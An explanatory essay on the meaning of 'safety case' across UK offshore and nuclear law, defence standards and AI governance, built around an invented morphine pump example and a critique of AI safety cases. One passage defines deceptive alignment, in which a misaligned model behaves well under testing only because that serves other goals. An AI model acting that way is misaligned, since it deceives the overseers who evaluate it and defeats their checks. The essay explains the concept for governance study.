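# How the Meaning of "Safety Case" Has Changed in AI Governance

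## What is a safety case, and what would it mean to dilute the term?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating environment. It is one kind of assurance case, a broader category that also includes arguments that a system is secure or reliable. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, as do makers of aircraft, medical devices and military equipment. British law requires them in several of these industries. The practice grew out of accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links it to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

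Since 2024, AI developers, researchers and governments have also used the term "safety case" for arguments about advanced AI models. Some safety engineers object that the name has been adopted more widely than the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI differ so much from established practice that they lose much of their usefulness. All three work at the University of York, long a centre of safety case research, so they come from the discipline where the term originated. Whether they are right depends on what a safety case contains and what would count as diluting the term.

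### An invented example

Infusion pumps deliver fluids and drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. In the United States, they were linked to about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls between 2005 and 2009. The W1 is an imaginary new pump that a manufacturer wants to sell to hospitals for giving morphine to adults after surgery. Patients can press a button to request an extra dose. The pump's hazards and safeguards resemble those in published examples.

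The safety case opens with the top-level claim that the W1 is acceptably safe for morphine pain relief in adults on a surgical ward. The context defines the terms of this claim. "The W1" means the hardware and software version in a particular design document. "Surgical ward" means a ward with trained nurses and a mains socket by the bed. "Acceptably safe" means that the manufacturer has reduced the risk from every known hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, which is what Hawkins means by "adequately safe" in a worked example of an insulin pump. The case does not cover use in children or at home.

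The argument then breaks the claim down, usually by hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists the broad hazards as delivery errors, the wrong therapy, contamination and traumatic injury. The worst hazard for the W1 is over-delivery, because too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing. This could happen if a nurse keys in the wrong rate, if the patient presses the button repeatedly, or if someone hangs the pump well above the patient and the drug flows in under gravity. Each cause gets its own sub-claim. One is that button presses cannot take the patient over the hourly limit, because the pump locks the button for a set time after each extra dose.

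Each sub-claim rests on evidence, such as test records, a fault analysis or a log of programming errors from a hospital trial. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) compares evidence without an argument to a trial in which the jury sees the exhibits but nobody explains their relevance. The paper's own example is an imaginary pump whose alarms must start between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery dies. A manufacturer can test this, but old batteries drain faster than new ones, and heavier electrical loads drain them faster still, so the tests are weak evidence unless they included old batteries and heavy loads. Even flawless tests wouldn't show whether ten minutes is long enough for a nurse to reach the bed, or whether anyone will hear the alarm over the other machines. The manufacturer has to answer such questions in the argument.

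Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same pumping error poses a small risk if the bag holds salt water but a grave one if it holds morphine. The British test for how far to reduce risk is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the manufacturer to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a barcode reader would catch most wrong-drug errors for a modest sum per pump, the W1 must have one. Posting a nurse at every bedside day and night would catch even more errors, but ALARP does not require it because the cost would far outweigh the benefit. Meeting ALARP is not always enough. In *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024), the UK Ministry of Defence calls for evidence that risks are both ALARP and tolerable, since a risk that nobody can practicably reduce may still be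 too high to accept.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all this. For example, the W1 will deliver morphine that a doctor should never have prescribed. Weinstock and Goodenough give a similar example, in which a doctor means to prescribe acenocoumarol, a drug against blood clots, but writes amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and the pump cannot detect the error. The duty holder, the person or organisation legally or contractually responsible for controlling the system's risks, must decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. For the W1, a named director of the manufacturer signs off on that decision.

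Work on a safety case continues after it is signed, because the case is meant to be through-life, covering the system from first design through operation to retirement. The Ministry of Defence starts the case at the concept stage, so that it can influence the design, and asks for updated reports before user trials, production and entry into service. These safety case reports summarise the case at a point in time for reviewers, while the case itself is the whole body of argument and evidence. Hawkins uses an insulin pump to show why the case has to stay open to revision. The list of hazards covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, until experience with earlier pumps reveals allergic reactions to the materials. The engineers then add that hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument, which they must support like the others. In his method, the people writing the case look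 for such challenges at every level of the argument while the design can still change, so that they do not simply collect support for a conclusion they already hold.

Large safety cases are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which comes from the British consultancy Adelard. Both put the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

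| Part of the case | In the invented W1 case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The W1 is acceptably safe for morphine pain relief in adults on a surgical ward | Goal | Claim |
| Context | Design version, trained nurses, meaning of "acceptably safe" | Context | Notes within the claim |
| Argument | Deal with each known hazard in turn | Strategy | Argument |
| Sub-claim | Button presses cannot exceed the hourly limit | Goal | Claim |
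| Evidence | Test records for the button lock | Solution | Evidence |
| Residual risk | The pump delivers a wrongly prescribed drug | No symbol of its own | No element of its own |

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) warns that diagramming an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true. The diagram lets readers see what the author asserts and challenge it.

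### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might ask it to carry out a series of computer break-ins, or measure how much it helps a novice towards making a biological weapon. If the model does badly, its developer may offer an inability argument, which claims that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Alignment concerns what a model tends to do with the capabilities it has. An aligned model acts as its developers and users intend, while a misaligned one may competently pursue something else. In what researchers call deceptive alignment, a misaligned model behaves well under test only because that serves its other goals. Feakins and colleagues use the name "alignment safety cases" for the safety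 cases that frontier developers and alignment researchers write. The context for the W1 pump fits on a page because the pump has one job, but the users and uses of a general-purpose model are far harder to write down.

### What dilution could mean

Suppose the manufacturer of the W1 had skipped most of this work, and had instead run a hundred pumps for a month, seen no overdose, and published the results under the title "safety case". The document would contain a claim and evidence, but no list of hazards, no reason to think a month is long enough, and no sign that the risk of an overdose influenced the design. This is dilution by missing content, the main charge that Feakins and colleagues bring against AI safety cases. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and not merely because the test planes didn't crash.

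Checking a safety case for missing content means checking its substance, not whether its diagram includes every type of element. GSN permits a direct link from goal to solution, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument element as optional where the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well. Feakins and colleagues fault one AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between, but the direct link alone is not a fault. The better objection is that "no risk" is a sweeping claim, and a reader needs to know how any set of test results could support it.

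A safety case can also keep all its content and lose its consequences. Suppose the manufacturer sends the full W1 safety case to a regulator who can keep the pump off the market, and puts an identical copy on its website on the day sales begin. Only the regulator's copy needs acceptance, a formal decision that the case meets the legal requirements. Nobody outside the company has to find the website copy convincing, and nothing happens if they do not.

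Real arrangements often fall between the two. The FDA recommends a safety case for infusion pumps, but its guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The manufacturer still has to show the regulator that the pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The pump must therefore pass a review, but the manufacturer does not have to submit a safety case. For AI, too, whether anyone must write a safety case is a separate question from whether anyone can stop a release when the argument for safety fails. Approval can also come with limits. ASEMS Online allows a defence project to pass a milestone with "caveats" on its safety case, provided that the responsible official considers how to tell users about the limits and how to enforce them.

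The remaining possibility is that the word "safety" comes to cover different harms while the document and its consequences stay the same. If the manufacturer of the W1 took "safe" to mean "causes no deaths", an overdose could leave a patient with brain damage and the top-level claim would still be true. One can test for this kind of change by listing the harms that could happen without making the claim false. A manufacturer could also use the word more broadly than the W1's case does, for example by counting the theft of patient records as a safety matter, and might then give overdoses less attention.

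According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers deal with physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. An influential early framework for AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues, covers catastrophes, defined as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known hazard, such as a model trained towards a badly specified goal, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches that level. The question is a serious one, but such a threshold limits only what one safety case covers. Developers may still handle smaller harms by other means, and whether each one does has to be checked.

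These kinds of dilution can occur separately. A regulator may require a safety case and receive one with little substance, while a company may write a thorough one that no one required. Evidence that AI safety cases lack legal force therefore doesn't show that their arguments are weak, and a safety case that defines harm narrowly can still examine the harms it covers rigorously.

Not every change of meaning weakens the term. Weinstock and Goodenough prefer a claim that the manufacturer has mitigated the possibility of a wrong dose to the stricter-sounding requirement that a pump always deliver the prescribed dose. Their reason is that no pump can clear a blocked line or correct a nurse's typing, and a claim that nobody can meet leaves no room to discuss what happens when things go wrong. Confining the W1 to adults on a surgical ward likewise makes its claim narrower and easier to defend.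 The FDA accepts qualitative as well as probabilistic arguments for pumps, so it need not be a drop in standards that much of the evidence about AI models is qualitative, unlike the failure rates of a machine part. A safety case can also add to the original concept by treating deception by the system itself as a hazard, which no pump manufacturer needed to do.

A change in meaning dilutes the term when it leads people who know the older meaning to place more confidence in a document than is justified. The engineering history therefore matters to the dispute. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the argument for AI safety cases as follows: safety-critical industries have used safety cases, their techniques can carry over to frontier AI, and so developers should use safety cases for frontier AI. If none of the techniques carries over, the history does not support the conclusion, and they think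 the practice of presenting evidence at deployment should then go by another name. This reasoning is sound, but it applies fully only if nothing carries over. If developers have adopted some of the techniques and not others, the history partly supports their use of the term. How much it does depends on whether the missing techniques are the ones that made safety cases work in the older industries.

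## What does UK law require of a safety case?

The safety case came into British regulation through the nuclear industry. After the Windscale fire, Parliament passed an Act in 1959 that made it illegal to run a commercial reactor without a government licence, and another Act in 1965 consolidated the licensing system. Applicants had to satisfy inspectors that the plant would be safe. People in the industry came to call the supporting documents the safety case, though neither Act defined the term.

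The government regulated the North Sea differently. Under a 1971 Act, it set detailed rules for offshore installations. The Department of Energy enforced these rules and was also responsible for developing Britain's oil and gas.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

On 6 July 1988, a maintenance crew on the Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from a pump and put a temporary metal cover over the opening. That evening a second pump failed, and the night shift, who did not know the valve was missing, started the first pump. Gas leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that brought gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 men, many of them in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for helicopters that could not land.

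Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report. He found that the operator had not properly run its permit system for maintenance, and that government inspections had been superficial. He recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator. He thought a company should write one mainly to assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. He also wanted a different regulator, and in 1991 the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety and had no responsibility for oil production.

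The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992, and by the end of 1995 HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation then operating. The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2005) replaced the 1992 regulations in April 2006 and still apply in internal waters such as estuaries. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) now apply further out. They implement a European directive that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and cover major environmental damage as well as injury.

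### The 2015 regulations, step by step

The 2015 offshore regulations place the main duties on the duty holder, which regulation 2(1) defines as the operator of a production installation or the owner of any other kind, such as a mobile drilling rig. The operator of a planned North Sea gas platform, for example, must prepare its safety case and cannot easily shed responsibility by hiring contractors. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance on the previous regulations, instructs inspectors to challenge any duty holder who claims that compliance is beyond its control merely because another firm manages the installation from day to day.

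The operator's duties start well before the platform is built. Under regulation 15, the operator must send the regulator a design notification early enough to take account of any comments in both the design and the safety case. Regulation 9 requires a verification scheme before the design is complete, in which an independent and competent person examines the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. The definition of these parts includes computer programs.

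Two provisions govern what goes into the safety case. Schedule 6 has 24 numbered paragraphs of particulars for a production installation. Many require facts, such as the operator's address, the maximum number of people on board, the layout of the plant, and the weather and sea conditions the platform may face. Others require the company to explain how it will protect people. Paragraph 19 covers the temporary refuge where workers can shelter after an accident, the routes to it, and the means of evacuating the platform from there, all of which failed the men on Piper Alpha. Paragraph 4 requires a summary of how workers took part in preparing the case.

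Regulation 16 demands more than description. The safety case must contain enough particulars "to demonstrate" that:

- the company's management system is adequate to ensure compliance with safety law and satisfactory management of contractors;
- the company has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks of major accidents, assessed their likelihood and consequences, and taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

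The operator has to cover these matters only as far as is reasonable at the time it sends in the case.

The law defines "major accident" to include any fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures someone on the installation, or has a significant potential to do so. For most other accidents at work, the threshold is death or serious injury to five or more people. One worker's fatal fall from a ladder is therefore not a major accident, although the company must still show that its management system will ensure compliance with the law on falls. Like some AI safety cases, the statutory safety case thus concentrates on severe harm, but its threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in Clymer and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe.

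The operator must send the finished case to the regulator at least six months before operation begins. For oil and gas, the regulator, which the regulations call the "competent authority", is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State. Under regulation 17, the operator must ensure that the platform does not operate until this authority has accepted the case, even if the six months have passed. Operation begins when the operator first drills a well that may release petroleum, or first brings petroleum onto the platform through a pipeline or well, whichever is earlier. Workers may live on the platform before then.

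Other activities have their own deadlines, which the regulator may shorten:

| What the company wants to do | Regulation | Minimum notice | What it needs from the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start production from a new platform | 17 | Six months | Acceptance of the safety case |
| Bring in a drilling rig to operate | 18 | Three months | Acceptance of the safety case |
| Convert a rig into a production installation | 19 | Three months | Acceptance of revisions |
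| Dismantle a fixed platform | 20 | Three months | Acceptance of revisions |
| Make a material change to an accepted case | 24 | Three months, or six weeks if it concerns joint work with another installation | Acceptance of revisions |
| Drill a well | 21 | 21 days | No objection |
| Begin joint work with another installation | 22 | 21 days | No objection |

For the last two activities, the company sends a notification instead of a safety case. It may go ahead if it gets no reply, whereas with a safety case it would have to wait.

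After the regulator accepts a safety case, Regulation 24 requires the duty holder to revise it when appropriate, including whenever the duty holder makes a material change to the installation. A revision that makes a material change to the case has no effect until the regulator accepts it, and moving a production platform to a new location always counts as such a change. Regulation 23 requires a thorough review within five years of the first acceptance and at least every five years after that. The regulator can also order a review at any time. The duty holder must send the regulator a summary of each review with its results, but the review does not need acceptance unless it leads to a material change.

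### What acceptance means

HSE inspectors use their professional judgement to decide whether to accept a safety case, and HSE warns them that accepting one does not mean declaring the installation safe. They can accept a case when it contains all the required information, its demonstrations are not deficient, and they see no evidence of a non-trivial breach of the law on major accident hazards. If they do see such a breach, the case must include a plan to correct it.

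The guidance lists several ways a demonstration can be deficient. The management system may be unlikely to secure compliance, or the audits unlikely to work. The company may have identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that its decisions probably rest on a false basis. Under the ALARP test, a demonstration is also deficient if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. An inspector who finds that the company has left out such a measure has a reason to refuse acceptance, even if the document is otherwise complete.

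Inspectors judge the case from the document and any clarifications from the company. HSE says it does not verify the case when deciding whether to accept it, which is why it treats a deliberately misleading safety case as a serious contravention. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the word might suggest. The independent examination under regulation 9 and later inspections of the platform provide some of the missing checks.

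### Does the law require a structured argument?

Regulation 2(2) defines a safety case as a document containing the particulars that regulation 16 and the relevant schedule specify. The definition does not mention claims, arguments, evidence or acceptance by the regulator. If the regulator rejects the document for our imaginary platform, the document may still be a safety case in law, provided that it contains the required particulars. The regulations use a separate term, "current safety case", for one that the regulator has accepted. Acceptance allows the company to act on the safety case.

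A completed form is not enough to satisfy the offshore regulations. A company can describe a refuge by listing its walls and doors, but it must give reasons to demonstrate that the refuge is a suitable measure. HSE reads "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove", so inspectors do not expect certainty, but they look for "a reasoned case for health and safety". The regulations do not prescribe a structure for this reasoning, so a company does not have to draw a diagram, break a top-level claim into sub-claims or link each one to its evidence. Those practices come from nuclear guidance and from defence and engineering standards.

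The offshore regulations require a prescribed list of contents and a regulator's decision before operation begins, but they do not explicitly require a structured argument. An AI developer that publishes a carefully structured argument does not by itself adopt either requirement, which complicates any appeal to the legal history of safety cases.

### Goal-setting regulation

A safety case needs reasoning because the law behind it sets goals. Goal-setting regulation states the aim and leaves the duty holder to choose and justify the means, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the means. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is goal-setting because it requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. Cullen wanted offshore law to work the same way.

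A prescriptive rule on fire protection might require a wall that can withstand a fire for an hour. A company can comply by installing the right wall, and an inspector can check it against the rule. But Piper Alpha's fire walls were not designed to withstand an explosion, and an explosion broke through them. A goal-setting rule would require the company to protect people from fire and explosion until they can escape. The company might choose stronger walls, a different layout or a smaller store of gas, and would have to explain why its choice was good enough.

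Goal-setting makes the duty holder work out how to meet the safety goals, and the duty holder usually knows the installation best. It also lets lawmakers regulate a technology before they know enough to write detailed rules for it. From 6 April 2026, companies that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen offshore must also have safety cases, according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. To do this, lawmakers widened definitions such as "production installation" and made HSE the sole competent authority for the new activities. The demonstrations in regulation 16 are almost the same as in the original 2015 text, except that an estimate of how well the company could respond to an oil spill is now required only for oil and gas.

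The disadvantage of goal-setting is that compliance is harder to judge. An inspector can measure a wall, but needs expertise to assess a company's argument that no wall is needed. The company also chooses the analysis the regulator will rely on. Goal-setting therefore depends on a regulator with the skill to find weaknesses in an argument and the power to act on them. The offshore regulations are partly prescriptive. An operator can choose how to make the platform safe, but must submit a case by a set deadline and cover the subjects listed in the schedules.

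### Nuclear sites, high-rise homes and other uses

The nuclear regulator's definition is closer to the engineering one. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to its inspectors, defines a nuclear safety case as all the documentation that a designer, licensee or duty holder develops to demonstrate high standards of nuclear safety and radioactive waste management. Under the guidance, these documents should form a hierarchy that sets out "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". The guidance does not prescribe a format, but a reader should be able to trace a claim that a reactor will shut down safely to the reasoning and tests behind it.

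In the UK nuclear industry, the legal duty to have a safety case comes from the conditions attached to each site's licence. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Conditions 19 to 22 and 35 require adequate documentation to justify safety when a licensee builds, modifies, commissions or decommissions a facility. Condition 14 covers the arrangements for producing safety cases, and condition 15 covers their periodic review. The regulator explicitly calls for claims, arguments and evidence in its guidance rather than in the licence conditions.

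ONR also expects the case to change over a facility's life. At the concept stage it is mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles, but by the time the plant operates it needs far more evidence and analysis. Like Cullen, ONR holds that the case is mainly for the duty holder and only secondarily for the regulator. It should give the duty holder the information it needs to manage the facility safely, so the people directly responsible for safety must be able to understand and use it.

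The law on high-rise homes uses the term more loosely. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. For occupied residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, the "principal accountable person", often the freeholder or a management company, must prepare a safety case report. The report assesses the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, and briefly describes the steps taken to manage them. The principal accountable person must give the Building Safety Regulator a copy on request, and the regulator considers it when deciding whether to certify that those in charge are meeting their duties. Unlike an oil company, the principal accountable person does not need the regulator to accept the report before anyone can use the building, and residents will often have lived there for decades by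 the time the regulator considers it.

Some documents serve a similar purpose under other names. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* describes regimes in which certain hazardous work can start or continue only with HSE's consent, a licence or an accepted safety case. Onshore chemical plants with large quantities of dangerous substances prepare "safety reports" to show that they can control the risk of major accidents. Railway operators once needed safety cases under regulations of that name, but since 2006 the law has required safety certificates and authorisations instead. A document's title alone is therefore not enough to tell how strong a regime is or whether its regulator can stop the work.

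### Legal consequences

Offshore, the following consequences attach to a safety case under the 2015 regulations:

- **Permission:** a platform may not operate without an accepted case. Breaking the regulations is a crime with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both (regulation 40). Under the 2005 regulations, HSE told inspectors to start from an improvement notice, which orders the company to put the breach right, and to consider prosecution.
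- **Commitment:** the duty holder must ensure that people follow the procedures in the accepted case that may affect health, safety or the environment (regulation 28). It has a defence if following them would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case.
- **Revision and suspension:** the regulator can order revisions, giving its reasons and at least 28 days to make them. If it does not accept the result, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating (regulation 25).
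- **Prohibition:** the regulator can also forbid operation by notifying the duty holder that the proposed measures against major accidents are insufficient (regulation 26).
- **Appeal:** a company can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, suspension or prohibition, but the decision stays in force in the meantime (regulation 37).

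## What do the standards mean by "safety case" and "assurance case"?

The offshore regulations require a company to give reasons but not to structure them in any particular way. The best-known definition of a safety case as a structured argument comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence writes for its contractors. Papers on AI safety cases often quote this definition. The standard binds a contractor only when the ministry puts it into a contract, and the ministry can agree to alter or waive individual clauses.

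### From prescribed processes to arguments

The Ministry of Defence issued an interim version of its safety management standard in April 1991 and replaced it in December 1996 with *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*. The main sections of the 1996 version covered subjects such as safety requirements, system safety analysis, data management and testing, and none had "safety case" in its title. Defence safety standards of this period were prescriptive.

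Issue 3, dated December 2004, moved from mandatory processes to goals, according to Hamilton (2005) in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. Suppliers now had to justify their systems with safety cases that contained explicit arguments and compelling evidence. This gave them more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf components. For example, a firm that fits a commercial radio in a tank may be unable to show that the radio's maker followed a military process, but it may be able to argue from tests and years of civilian use that the radio is safe in the tank. Hamilton expected difficulties because both suppliers and buyers would need new skills.

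The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), known as Issue 4, clarified the text and dropped the "interim" label. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues write in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that the standard's goal-based approach left projects without clear guidance on judging software. The Chinook Mark 3 helicopter team, for instance, had difficulty determining whether the aircraft's engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The ministry commissioned a guide to best practice, which Menon and colleagues summarise.

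Later issues kept the definition of a safety case. It appears in *Safety Case*, a glossary entry on ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence's safety website, with Issue 6 given as the source. Issue 7 followed in February 2017. The most recent version is Issue 8, the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which mainly replaced "should" with "shall" in every requirement, "to avoid commercial ambiguity". In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A contractor therefore had some room to treat the affected clauses as advice under Issue 7, but must comply with them under Issue 8 unless the ministry agrees otherwise.

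### The definition and its three adjectives

In Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system "for a given application in a given operating environment". The glossary of Issue 8 drops the word "operating" and extends the definition from systems to products and services. It also adds a sentence extending the case to the whole life of the system, and to procedures and people as well as physical components. A safety case for a warship, for example, has to cover the crew's training as well as the hull and engines. Quoting only the Issue 4 definition leaves out the whole life of the system, although a separate clause of Issue 4 already required contractors to address it.

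Neither issue defines the three adjectives. Their meaning has to come from the surrounding clauses and from engineering guidance.

A compelling case is strong enough to convince a critical reader. According to Issue 4, the amount of evidence needed depends on the potential risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. The evidence must also be diverse, so that an error in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument. Suppose the only evidence for the button lock on the W1, the imaginary morphine pump, is a set of bench tests, and the clock on the test rig ran fast. The lock may then last less time than the manufacturer believes. A separate analysis of the software could have revealed the error.

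ASEMS Online also ranks types of argument. The ministry prefers deductive arguments, in which the evidence already contains the conclusion, to inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence. It ranks appeals to expert judgement or custom last. If a dial has ten positions and engineers test all ten, they can deduce that every position worked. If they test a thousand of the millions of possible sequences of button presses, they have to extrapolate to the rest. The ministry also gives more weight to evidence about the product than to evidence that its makers followed a good process.

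Menon and colleagues call a gap in information that weakens confidence in a claim an "assurance deficit", and consider such deficits almost inevitable, even in a compelling case. The developer must identify every deficit and show that it searched for evidence against its own claims. It can justify a deficit if closing it would cost far more than the benefit is worth, which applies ALARP reasoning to evidence. If a deficit is unjustified and nobody has a plan to reduce it, the project leaves normal development while managers look for a remedy, and they may end the project if they find none.

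A comprehensible case is one that its readers can follow. The Ministry of Defence recommends a single safety case where possible, but acknowledges that one document can grow too large to understand. The official who approves a project may need a short summary, while a regulator needs the technical argument and references to the underlying documents. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls for unambiguous language, defined terms and a readable font size. Clarity matters for safety because reviewers must be able to trace a claim to its evidence to tell whether that evidence is missing.

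In logic, an argument is "valid" if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Suppose the W1 locks its button for ten minutes after each extra dose. It follows that a patient can get no more than six extra doses in an hour. If changing the battery resets the lock, the argument is still valid, but it is not sound because a premise is false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group likewise calls a case valid but "not yet sound" while some claims lack evidence. This is normal early in a project, but the group wants critical reviews so that engineers do not simply produce evidence for whatever they first claimed.

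Besides logical validity, the ministry's Issue 8 requires the contractor to demonstrate that the arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy", and to update the safety case after changes so that it remains valid. If a software update shortens the W1's lock to five minutes, patients can get twelve extra doses an hour, and the old case no longer describes the pump accurately. The safety requirements have to be right as well. A limit of six doses could be too high for a frail patient even if the W1 never exceeds it.

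### Hazards, context and AI in the defence standard

The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to identify all hazards, from all credible causes, within the scope agreed in the contract. This includes new kinds of failure in novel technology and the unwanted effects of a system that is working normally. For example, a W1 that correctly stops when it detects air in the tube may leave the patient in pain until a nurse arrives.

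Issue 8 makes some allowance for AI. With machine learning, engineers may be unable to trace a safety requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it, in which case the contractor must provide an alternative argument. When an autonomous system behaves unexpectedly, the contractor must determine whether the behaviour is part of the design or evidence against the safety case. The ministry still expects the contractor to analyse hazards and argue that the system is safe for a defined use.

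Some suppliers do not know how the customer will use their product. The guidance in Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives the example of an off-the-shelf winch. Its maker can list hazards such as trapped hands, jamming and load limits, but the risk to life depends on whether a ship uses the winch to take on supplies or to lower a lifeboat. The maker may therefore supply only an "information set safety summary". The safety case covers the whole lifeboat system, and that system's engineers may decide to add a guard.

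The developer of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position when other companies build products on the model. By analogy, the developer would give those companies a summary of what it knows about the model's failures and limits, and each company would write a safety case for its own use of the model. The analogy is weaker when the developer also runs the service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the developer can then observe and restrict how people use the model.

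Military aviation distinguishes the terms more sharply. Each air system has one safety case, and contractors contribute "safety assessments" to it. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual *MASSC Issue 3*, the duty holder who operates the aircraft is responsible for the safety case, as offshore operators are for theirs.

### The safety case and the safety case report

Readers outside a project usually see only the safety case report, which summarises the full argument and evidence. Under Issue 8 of the standard, the contractor may not have to hand over the full case. If the Ministry of Defence wants to pass the full case to another company that will maintain the equipment, the Ministry has to arrange this in the contract.

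The report must contain the key parts of the argument, the assumptions behind it and the limits on safe use. A reader should in principle be able to use the report to find the complete safety case, including any evidence against its claims. Where evidence is missing, the contractor must explain why the system should operate anyway and how to reduce the residual risk. Early reports may lack a complete argument, but they must show progress towards one. The contractor condenses the report further into a "command summary" for the officer in charge of an operation.

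According to ASEMS Online, officials can approve the report, but nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. By authorising the report, the responsible member of the project accepts the safety risks. The contractor cannot accept risk to life on the ministry's behalf. If the contractor provides a service, such as air-to-air refuelling, the ministry must approve the report before the service begins.

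The ministry also treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case, and the duty holder then decides whether to use the system anyway. If a risk remains unacceptable after the project has taken every practicable measure, the project must refer it to senior officials and record any agreement to accept it, with the reasons. The case must also withstand attempts to refute it throughout the system's life. If new evidence undermines an argument that officials had accepted, the ministry expects the project to reassess the system's safety and, in serious cases, withdraw the system from service.

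A published document titled "safety case" may therefore be a report on a much larger body of work, or it may be the entire case. A report can be short, but it should refer readers to the rest of the case.

### What counts as safe

The definition of a safety case depends on the meaning of "safe". The general reference is ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Its 2014 edition defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on the current values of society. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

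Under this definition, a safe product can still hurt someone. Guide 51 advises committees not to use "safe" or "safety" as a descriptive adjective, because readers may take it as a guarantee. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example.

Defence Standard 00-56 has changed its definition of "safe". In 2007 the Ministry of Defence counted a system as safe only if someone had demonstrated that its risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and either tolerable or low enough to be broadly acceptable. The system also had to meet any relevant prescriptive requirements. Issue 8 defines safe as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", with no mention of a demonstration or ALARP. The ministry still requires risks to life to be ALARP and tolerable.

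The meaning of "harm" changed too. In 2007 it covered death, physical injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. By 2023 it covered only effects on people, but explicitly included psychological injury. A fire that destroys an empty warehouse is therefore harm under the 2007 definition but not under the 2023 one. Safety engineers have changed what "safety" covers while barely changing the definition of a safety case. An AI document that lists different harms therefore does not necessarily depart from engineering practice, and its list has to be judged on which harms it leaves out and why.

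### Assurance cases under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026

The main international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which has four parts. Part 1 covers concepts and vocabulary, Part 2 the assurance case, Part 3 integrity levels (how much confidence in a system is required), and Part 4 assurance over the life cycle.

The standard's definition, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes in its guidance, calls an assurance case a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports the contention that its top-level claim is satisfied. "Auditable" means that someone else can check it. The case must contain:

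- **A top-level claim**, or several, about a property of the system.
- **An argument** that logically links the evidence and any assumptions to the claim.
- **Evidence** that supports the argument.
- **Explicit assumptions**, where the argument relies on something for which the authors offer no evidence.
- **A justification** for the choice of top-level claim and the method of reasoning.

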